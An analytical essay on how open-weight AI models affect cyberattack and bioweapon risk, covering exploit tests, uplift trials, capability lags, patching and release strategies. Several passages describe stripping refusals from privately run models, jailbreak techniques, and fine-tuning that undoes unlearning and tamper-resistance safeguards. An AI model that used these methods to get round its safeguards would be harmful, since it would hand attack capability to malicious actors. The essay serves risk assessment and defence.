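The research group Epoch AI came closest to a realistic test of browser attacks. It gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack current versions of Firefox, using only what was public when each version came out, including security fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Opening a web page would have been enough to give the attacker a file from the user's computer.

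These were complete attacks on software with around 200 million users, and the flaws were too new for the model to have memorised them. None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work, so their ability to monitor use didn't prevent the attacks. However, the attacks on the most recent versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Each attack cost only about $1,000, but Epoch had first spent more than $100,000 preparing the Firefox experiments. Epoch spent a similar amount on Chrome, and GLM-5.3 still couldn't break in. Ament and colleagues don't take this as good evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

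Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than earlier ones, including antivirus software running during the attacks. K3.1 Pro completed one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once. Neither model finished the hardest network. With ten attempts each, a difference of one success is too small to show which model is better, but an open-weight model had clearly reached the level of a closed model that Anthropic offers only under restrictions. K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, so the testers didn't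 need to alter or trick it.

### Attacks traced to open models

Investigators have linked few real attacks to open-weight models, and the evidence is often incomplete.

The most serious suspected case took place in Taiwan. Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, says AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days in July 2026. Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency among the targets. Taiwan's government confirmed that hackers had used AI against its agencies that month.

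The attacker's identity is less certain. Outside experts suspect China, and TechRadar ran the headline *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. But neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm where the attack came from, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), and the digital ministry said only that it came from overseas.

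Accounts also differ on how much the AI did. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes this was the first publicly known fully automated attack on a government. The ministry described a "hybrid approach" that combined ordinary hacking with AI agents such as OpenClaw.

The case shows that agents can help with a large intrusion into government systems, but the evidence is weakest, and only suggestive, on what open-weight models contributed. TechRadar reports that the attackers used eight AI models and calls the attack fully open source. But users can connect OpenClaw, which is open-source software that directs a model, to a closed model as easily as to an open one, so the agents could have run on models whose weights weren't public. If some of the models were closed, their developers could have records of the attack.

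An earlier case has a clearer link to an open model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware called LameHug, which used Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's open-weight model with 32 billion weights, to write its commands while it was running. The team attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face's servers instead of running it privately, as open weights allow, so a host could have cut them off. A competent hacker could have written the commands in advance, so the case is good evidence that attackers used an open model but poor evidence that it made them more capable.

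In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so an attacker can demand payment) built around OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. A count of attacks that used open models would have wrongly included it if the count relied on early press reports.

Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud machines they had hijacked, according to 日本時事新聞. Such attackers don't pay for hardware or hosting, and any account records point to the victim.

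Nathan Lambert noted that by early October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is fair evidence against an immediate wave of damaging attacks. It is weaker evidence against quieter ones, since a break-in using a private copy of the model might leave no sign that the model was involved, and espionage groups try to stay hidden for months. A month is also a short time for criminals to build new tools around a model.

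### Why information is only one barrier to a biological weapon

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain a dangerous organism, produce it, keep it dangerous and get it to people. Knowing how helps, but the person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Experienced laboratory workers notice when something looks wrong and can usually guess why. They learn much of this from their own mistakes, and written instructions often omit it.

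The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, property and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it is not known to have killed anybody with either. In 1995 it released the chemical weapon sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, stressed how much a lack of hands-on knowledge had hindered the cult's biological work.

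The Aum case would be less reassuring if models could supply that kind of knowledge, and some evidence suggests they can supply part of it. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published a test of practical problems in virology. Expert virologists with internet access got 22.1% right on questions tailored to their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 got 43.8%. A model can therefore give better written advice about a failed experiment than many specialists. But the question writers had already noticed and described the relevant details, which a beginner may not know how to do.

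### From little uplift to mixed results

Early studies found that language models gave would-be attackers little extra help. In a January 2024 study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the research organisation RAND, twelve teams of three people planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

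The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half used only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results were reasonable grounds for calm about the models of 2023, but they are now out of date, and the earlier study's twelve teams were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

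Anthropic's 2025 trial found a larger effect than the early studies did. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Partly because of this result, Anthropic released the model with stricter protections.

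*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a larger comparison by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations, covered eight sets of biology problems that didn't require a laboratory. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an uncertainty range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did even better than the novices using them.

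Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That lowers the marginal risk of publishing weights, but it is at least as good a reason to improve the safeguards on closed models.

All of these studies assessed answers or plans, and a good plan doesn't kill anyone unless somebody can carry it out.

### A trial in a real laboratory

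*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the process for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

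| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With language models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main series of tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

In the first result, five people succeeded without a model and four with one. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each one. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

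This is the best available evidence on whether a chatbot can turn a beginner into a capable laboratory worker, and it suggests that chatbots could not do so in mid-2025. It doesn't rule out a worrying increase in the small share of people who succeed. The researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. Such a doubling could matter enormously for the risk of a pandemic before anyone noticed it, whereas in fraud the losses would make it easy to notice.

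Models made novices about four times as accurate on written tests, but perhaps 1.4 times as successful at a laboratory task. If that gap persists, written tests will keep overestimating how much a release helps beginners. The gap may narrow, because people are getting better at using models, and models are getting better at interpreting photographs and video of experiments.

### What testers say about current open models

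Little of this evidence concerns the open-weight models of 2026, which are much stronger than the gpt-oss model that OpenAI retrained and tested in 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about four months after the laboratory trial ended. So people can probably now download a model at least as able overall as those the novices used, though its laboratory advice may not be as good.

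Open models are also closer to closed ones in scientific knowledge than in building exploits. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9%. On science olympiad problems, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. By these measures, withholding the next open-weight model would therefore keep less new scientific knowledge than new hacking skill from an attacker. However, the science tests cover general science, not weapons.

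CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models, and in greater detail. Techniques for tricking models into answering often made its replies less detailed, but someone running the model privately could remove the refusals instead. CAISI's test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A detailed wrong answer would therefore count as a failure of the safeguards, even though it would waste an attacker's time.

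The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 covered only hacking, as did the tests of GLM-5.3 by Japanese evaluators and Irregular. It would be useful to repeat the laboratory trial with a current open-weight model whose refusals had been removed, and with enough people to detect a doubling in success. Participants would still have to work with harmless substitutes, since nobody can ethically test the whole process. Researchers therefore can't measure how much a model helps someone obtain or spread a dangerous organism, and have to rely on expert judgment.

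The trials also provide very little evidence about skilled people. The two early studies included trained biologists but used models from 2023, and the later trials with large samples recruited novices. A model that barely helps a beginner with basic lab work might be much more useful to someone like the graduate researcher in James Zhang's taxonomy.

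## Whether defenders can prepare before open models catch up

Nobody can recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but organisations can repair the software that people would use them to attack. Many supporters of keeping the strongest models closed accept that dangerous abilities will spread, and want only to delay this until defenders are ready. Their plan has four steps:

1. A developer builds a closed model with a new ability and lets defenders use it.
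2. Defenders find flaws in their software with it.
3. They fix the flaws, and users install the fixes.
4. An open-weight model reaches the same ability, and attackers who use it find less to attack.

The plan works only if the lag is longer than everything defenders have to do in the meantime:

time to spare = lag − (time to get the model + time to find flaws + time to write fixes + time to install them)

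### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that did as well on the same tests, and counting the months between the two. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for hacking in July 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared overall scores, as Epoch AI had done in May. CAISI tested both hacking and overall ability.

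| Measured by | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
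| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | 93 days |

AISI's 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, breaking codes and taking programs apart to see how they work. The tasks fall into four levels: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit those with one to three years in the field, 19 suit those with three to ten years, and 8 need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as two closed models from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether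 GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan.

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so closed models' lead had shortened. But it warned that open models might not match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. They have since matched much of that improvement. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held", because Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5 from June.

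The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models in hacking, while Lee and Barry put it 6 to 7 months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers train their models to do well on public tests, or because the answers get into the training data by accident. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind at release, further than Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) or Kimi K3 (95).

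The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag grows by one day each day until the next strong open release, then drops. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The count therefore leaves out the lead that matters most to this argument, when a developer shares a model only with selected defenders.

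Defenders would be unwise to plan around the average lag. If they need five months to prepare and open models catch up in four, attackers will have a month to exploit systems that aren't yet protected.

### What an attack costs once the weights are out

Open models also make attacks cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. V4-Pro was weaker on these networks, so its lower price partly reflects lower capability. But AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For work within V4-Pro's ability, an attacker could make about 45 attempts for the price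 of one with Opus 4.5.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in AISI's latest tests cost about $42 each. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts on the easiest network. If failed attempts cost the same, the total cost per success was about $140, which is still trivial for a criminal group. The test networks had no human defenders, so a real break-in would probably cost more.

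Private use is getting cheaper as well. In September 2026 the programmer jyn estimated in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, would run on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. Other people had already posted a version of it without refusals. A year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Defenders therefore have longer to prepare for amateurs with a home computer than for groups that can rent a server.

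### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, through Project Glasswing, gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published on 22 May, said that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

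Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which many other programs depend on. People then had to deal with the results:

| Stage by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws that security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws they confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
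| Flaws maintainers had fixed | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to see reports straight away. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. It also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had some good reasons for the low number of fixes. The industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and for many of these flaws that period had not yet ended. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would also help attackers. But the secrecy leaves outsiders relying on a company that benefits from its model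 looking powerful. CAISI's tests support Anthropic on the separate skill of building exploits, where Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If maintainers took the full 90 days to fix a flaw found on the first day, users had 50 days to install the fix. For flaws found after 27 May, the 90 days ended after GLM-5.3's release. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations were to join the project from 2 June, so they had at most 84 days before the release. For many flaws, the lead was probably too short for an ordinary patching schedule. Organisations fixing their own code could move faster, which is largely why Anthropic's customers were able to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale.

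Most defenders never had Mythos Preview. They gained from fixes to software that they and Glasswing's partners both used, and they could use weaker closed models on their own systems. But they couldn't start looking for flaws that only a model like Mythos Preview could find until the day attackers could too. Martin reports that in June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls. Any head start therefore depends on one company and one government, which makes it of little use to a hospital in another country.

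Z.ai gave its chosen security partners an eleven-day head start, less than the two weeks it took on average to fix a single serious flaw.

### Lambert's prediction and the October flaws

In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start and that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Early in October, Lambert argued that the head start had hardly been necessary. He wrote that if somebody had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a new kind of danger. His evidence was the lack of visible harm from GLM-5.3, and he challenged people who feared open models to treat their warnings as a prediction that events could disprove.

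Little visible harm after August is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because there would also be little harm if Glasswing worked. Defenders had spent four and a half months repairing software before GLM-5.3 came out, whereas an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have let attackers target the software before those repairs. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could check whether break-ins rose after August at organisations that missed the repairs.

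A run of critical flaws later in October came to be called "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, according to the Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026). GitLab, which many programmers use to store their code, also had a serious flaw. On 29 October, thieves stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

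Lambert partly revised the prediction the next day and regretted not having defined "fine". He thought the word understated an expensive change in how companies maintain software, and that some people in AI safety deserved credit for predicting a period of instability. He still expected the industry to muddle through.

The October flaws are weaker evidence against Lambert than they look. A reported flaw gives attackers an opportunity, but it isn't an attack, and reporting it lets defenders fix it. The researchers who found PHP2Shell used "advanced AI models", which could mean closed or open ones. If they used closed models, they would have found the flaws even if nobody had published weights.

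Equinor, Europe's largest gas supplier, confirmed in November that somebody had attacked its computer systems, though production continued. Norway's security authority reported that successful attacks on Norwegian companies had tripled in six months. Investigators attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a group linked to North Korea. This attribution doesn't show which model the group used, or whether it needed one, and thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before language models could hack. The Norwegian trend is more worrying because it covers many companies and overlaps with the release of capable open models, though cheaper closed models, more attackers or better detection could also explain it.

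### How a fix can help attackers

Attackers can use open models to exploit flaws that closed models find. An open-source project usually publishes the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack people who are still running the old version. Security researchers call the time between the fix's publication and the user's update the patch gap. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase.

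Ament and colleagues tested the patch gap by using GLM-5.3 to break into six successive versions of Firefox. The model's fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox now gets weekly updates. If an attacker needs two days and the fix arrives with the next update, the attacker has about five days to use the exploit, and longer against anyone who is slow to install the update.

Each step took considerable work. In one attempt, the model used a published fix to gain control over part of the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the user's files. It then had to diagnose crashes and add further stages to the attack. Reading fixes alone was not enough to attack the newest versions. Lambert points out that a criminal would also have to get people to visit the malicious website.

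The experiment nonetheless exposes a weakness in the plan to prepare during the lead. Attackers can learn where to look from every fix that Glasswing's partners publish, and the number of fixes is rising fast. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and avoid publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine those flaws. Companies that never publish their code are also at risk, since models are getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code. Anthropic has shown Mythos doing this with Windows.

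### Do attack and defence gain equally?

Some supporters of open models argue that release is roughly neutral for security because attackers and defenders get the same tool. Lambert describes open models as providing balance. But both sides can improve equally without the risk staying the same. Suppose a program has n serious flaws, an attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one in time with probability d. Then:

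chance that the attacker has a usable flaw = 1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ⁿ

With ten flaws and some invented probabilities, this gives:

| Attacker finds each flaw | Defender finds and fixes it in time | Chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 50% | 13% | 99.7% |

In the first four rows, both sides improve by the same amount each time. The risk rises at first because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, then falls once the defender misses almost nothing. This fits Anthropic's view that models will eventually make software far safer, but that the period before then is dangerous.

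In the fifth row, the defender's head start with a better model cuts the risk from 94% to 40%. In the last row, the defender's model finds 90% of the flaws, but people fix only 14% of those in time, which removes nearly all the benefit of the head start. That 14% is the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had fixed by 22 May. The formula treats the two searches as independent, which is too pessimistic if both sides use similar models and find the same flaws first. Even so, faster fixing would probably help defenders more than an even better model for finding flaws.

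Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, explains why defenders are slow to fix vulnerabilities. An attacker who tries a thousand exploits and fails with 997 still succeeds with the other three. A defender who installs one bad fix may stop a company from paying its staff or take down a hospital. Defenders therefore need tests, approvals and budgets that attackers don't. Ellis also describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software depends on it. If a supplier has gone out of business, a model can't make it issue an update.

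Ellis concludes that defenders will not catch up on their present course, but this seems too pessimistic about those with the most resources. Google's Chrome, for example, withstood GLM-5.3 in Epoch's tests. Defenders can also see their own code and logs, which most attackers can't, and a fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall. The evidence so far suggests that whether defenders can prepare in time depends on who they are.

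### Small organisations and rushed fixes

Small organisations gain least from closed models' lead over open ones because they have few people to act on what a model finds. Google can assign a team to Chrome's flaws, but the PHP Foundation, which supports the language behind most of the world's websites, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. A small business has even less capacity and often waits for a supplier to update its systems. Its network may also be the small, poorly defended kind that UK AISI and CAISI judged Kimi K3 able to attack.

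Installing security fixes faster can break systems. Microsoft's security update for November 2026 covered 1,252 flaws. If an organisation needed all of those fixes and each had a one in a thousand chance of breaking something important, the chance that at least one would do so would be 71%. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026), Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter who now runs a company in the field, said that every organisation's systems are different and that something usually breaks. But waiting is also risky. Perlroth said that attackers have, on average, been exploiting a flaw for seven days by the time a company releases a fix.

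Thompson attributes most of the outages in mid-November to rushed fixes. That is plausible for some of them, but Microsoft blamed its own outage, which affected at least 74 countries on 12 November, on a defect that had been in its software for months. The defect caused servers to fail when traffic rose, and attempts to redirect the traffic overloaded others. Criminals then sent out fake outage notices to steal passwords. In the clearest case of damage from defence, which was smaller, several European governments switched off websites as a precaution when the PHP fixes came out on 21 October.

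More capable models create work and disruption even when no attack succeeds. People who judge an open release only by the attacks that follow will miss these effects. Open weights don't cause all of them, though, since closed models also find flaws that need fixing.

Some officials already assume that open models will keep catching up with closed ones. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep strong hacking models from malicious actors, and agreed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Today's best closed models include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2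 Astra, which have completed the simulated network that neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete.

### Biology

The lag in biology may be about as short. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But defenders can do much less with the time in biology, because they can't immunize people against a pathogen as quickly as developers can fix software. A model that finds a flaw in a browser can often help write the fix, and the developer can send it to millions of people within days.

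The nearest equivalent is a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, but it was still longer than any of the lags in hacking that AISI measured. Developers also couldn't start until they knew which virus they were fighting, and defenders can't know that before an attack.

Defenders in biology can prepare in more general ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks, storing protective masks and improving ventilation. Most of this depends more on money, laws and factories than on access to the strongest model. The lead that closed models have over open ones gives defenders in computer security a better tool and some time to use it, but in biology it mainly gives them time, which governments have to decide to use.

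### How long platforms and governments took

Social media companies were slow to reduce harm even though they had complete control of their systems. Facebook set the angry emoji's value to zero 14 months after staff proposed cutting the value of emoji reactions. That delay is at least twice the lag AISI measured in July. In Myanmar, Facebook banned the military's leaders a year after the army began its campaign against the Rohingya.

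Governments took longer. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their systems, began to apply to them in August 2023, more than five years after Facebook introduced its points for comments and reactions. American juries reached their verdicts against Meta and YouTube only in 2026.

Facebook delayed partly to protect engagement. Companies have more reason to fix software flaws when their own systems or customers are at risk, and Mozilla and Google now release updates to Firefox and Chrome every week. The incentive is weaker for a manufacturer whose old routers let attackers into other people's networks. It is weaker still for defences against a pandemic, which protect everyone and earn little before a disaster. Governments would have to require or pay for those defences, and they took years to act on social media even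 after the harm was public. A large company may be able to repair its own software in the four to seven months before open models catch up, but a government is unlikely to pass and enforce a law on DNA screening in that time.

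## Release choices between full publication and none

A developer worried about its model has options besides publishing or withholding the weights. It can change what the model learns, who gets it first, how much of it they get, and when. These choices lower different factors in the earlier harm calculation, which multiplied the number of malicious actors (N), the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds (q) and the average loss.

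| Choice | What it lowers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | q | The attacker gives the model the missing text |
| Train the model to resist tampering | N, since fewer people can alter it | Somebody tampers for longer and posts the result |
| Delay the weights | q, if defenders use the time | Defenders need longer than the delay |
| Give vetted defenders the model first | q | Many vulnerable organisations aren't on the list |
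| Let only approved people download it | N | One of them leaks the file |
| Publish a weaker version | q | Somebody trains the ability back in |

### Filtering the training data

A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge it withholds, so fine-tuning can bring that knowledge out with little computing. Filtering the training data keeps the knowledge out from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data without text about biological threats. A search for telltale terms picked out suspicious documents, which a small language model then classified. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

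The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects.

But a filtered model could still answer questions about a relevant textbook or scientific paper when the researchers put it into the prompt. Anyone running a model privately can connect it to a search engine, so filtering probably hinders a novice more than a trained biologist, who knows which papers to look for. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a field will also search it less well, as a person would, but they know of no test of this in large models.

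The filter also removed many harmless documents, and GLM-5.3 has about 110 times as many weights as the models in the study. Nobody knows whether larger models, which can learn more from less text, need stricter filtering. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's attempt to filter data for gpt-oss didn't work, and they conclude that the details of the method matter a lot. They still rate filtering as one of the more durable safeguards. O'Brien and Casper worked on both this survey and the filtering experiment, but Bengio and colleagues also judged filtering sturdier than the alternatives in a November 2025 update to their report.

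Filtering looks much less promising for hacking. Attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, and a model without it could not have helped Hugging Face read its logs. Models can also learn to hack through practice, which deleting documents doesn't prevent. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws in practice environments, and its ability to exploit them also rose, more than the company had intended.

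### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods work on a model that has already learned something dangerous. "Unlearning" trains the model to lose knowledge of a subject. Tamper-resistant training exposes it to simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning has less effect.

Inventors of these defences often report that the defences survive thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack them, the best defences survive several hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues conclude from similar results that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Defences that last longer usually make the model worse at other things.

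Even a large improvement in tamper resistance might not matter much, because thousands of steps of fine-tuning can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a method made tampering 100 times as expensive, a criminal group could still afford it and could then share the altered model. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and hope only to make the work burdensome.

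### What a two-week delay can achieve

Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, and published them after eleven days. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, present this as an example of careful release. But Z.ai was already selling the model through its API during the delay, so attackers could use it, though Z.ai could log what they did.

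Delay alone prevents very little harm. In the earlier invented example, a release raised the success rate of fraud from 1% to 1.5% and added $10 million a year in losses. Postponing that release by eleven days would save about $300,000 one time. If defenders used those days to hold the success rate to 1.45%, they would save $1 million every year.

In eleven days, a company that controls its own code can run the model on its most exposed software and fix the worst flaws, but most volunteers who maintain open-source software need longer.

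Eleven days is also a short time to learn what a model can do. Japan's AI Safety Institute badly underrated GLM-5.3 until it corrected its settings, and a tester with a deadline might have missed the error. Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox came weeks after the weights were released. A test before release also protects people only if some result would stop the release. Z.ai says it published once the evaluations were complete, but it had announced the approximate date before they were finished.

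A delay to cover the usual 90-day disclosure period would have ended on 12 November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so attackers would have had a comparable model before the delay ended.

### Sharing part of a model, or sharing it with some people

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to larger and larger groups and watches what they do with it. A developer can also let people run a model on their own machines without giving them all of it, for example by keeping some of its layers on the developer's server. But attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and the user's machine and the server have to exchange data for every token, which is slow. Encryption can let a model run without revealing its weights, but Casper and colleagues report that it is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 has more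 than 10,000 times as many.

Another option is to let only approved people download the weights. Meta tried a loose version of this with LLaMA, and somebody leaked the weights. If each approved user had a hypothetical 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 users and 92% with 500. Approved downloads may therefore work for a few laboratories, but probably not for a whole research community.

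OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable hacking models private and require organisations to register before using the models. This gives defenders an advantage as long as no open model catches up, whereas Z.ai's partners lost their advantage on the day Z.ai released its weights.

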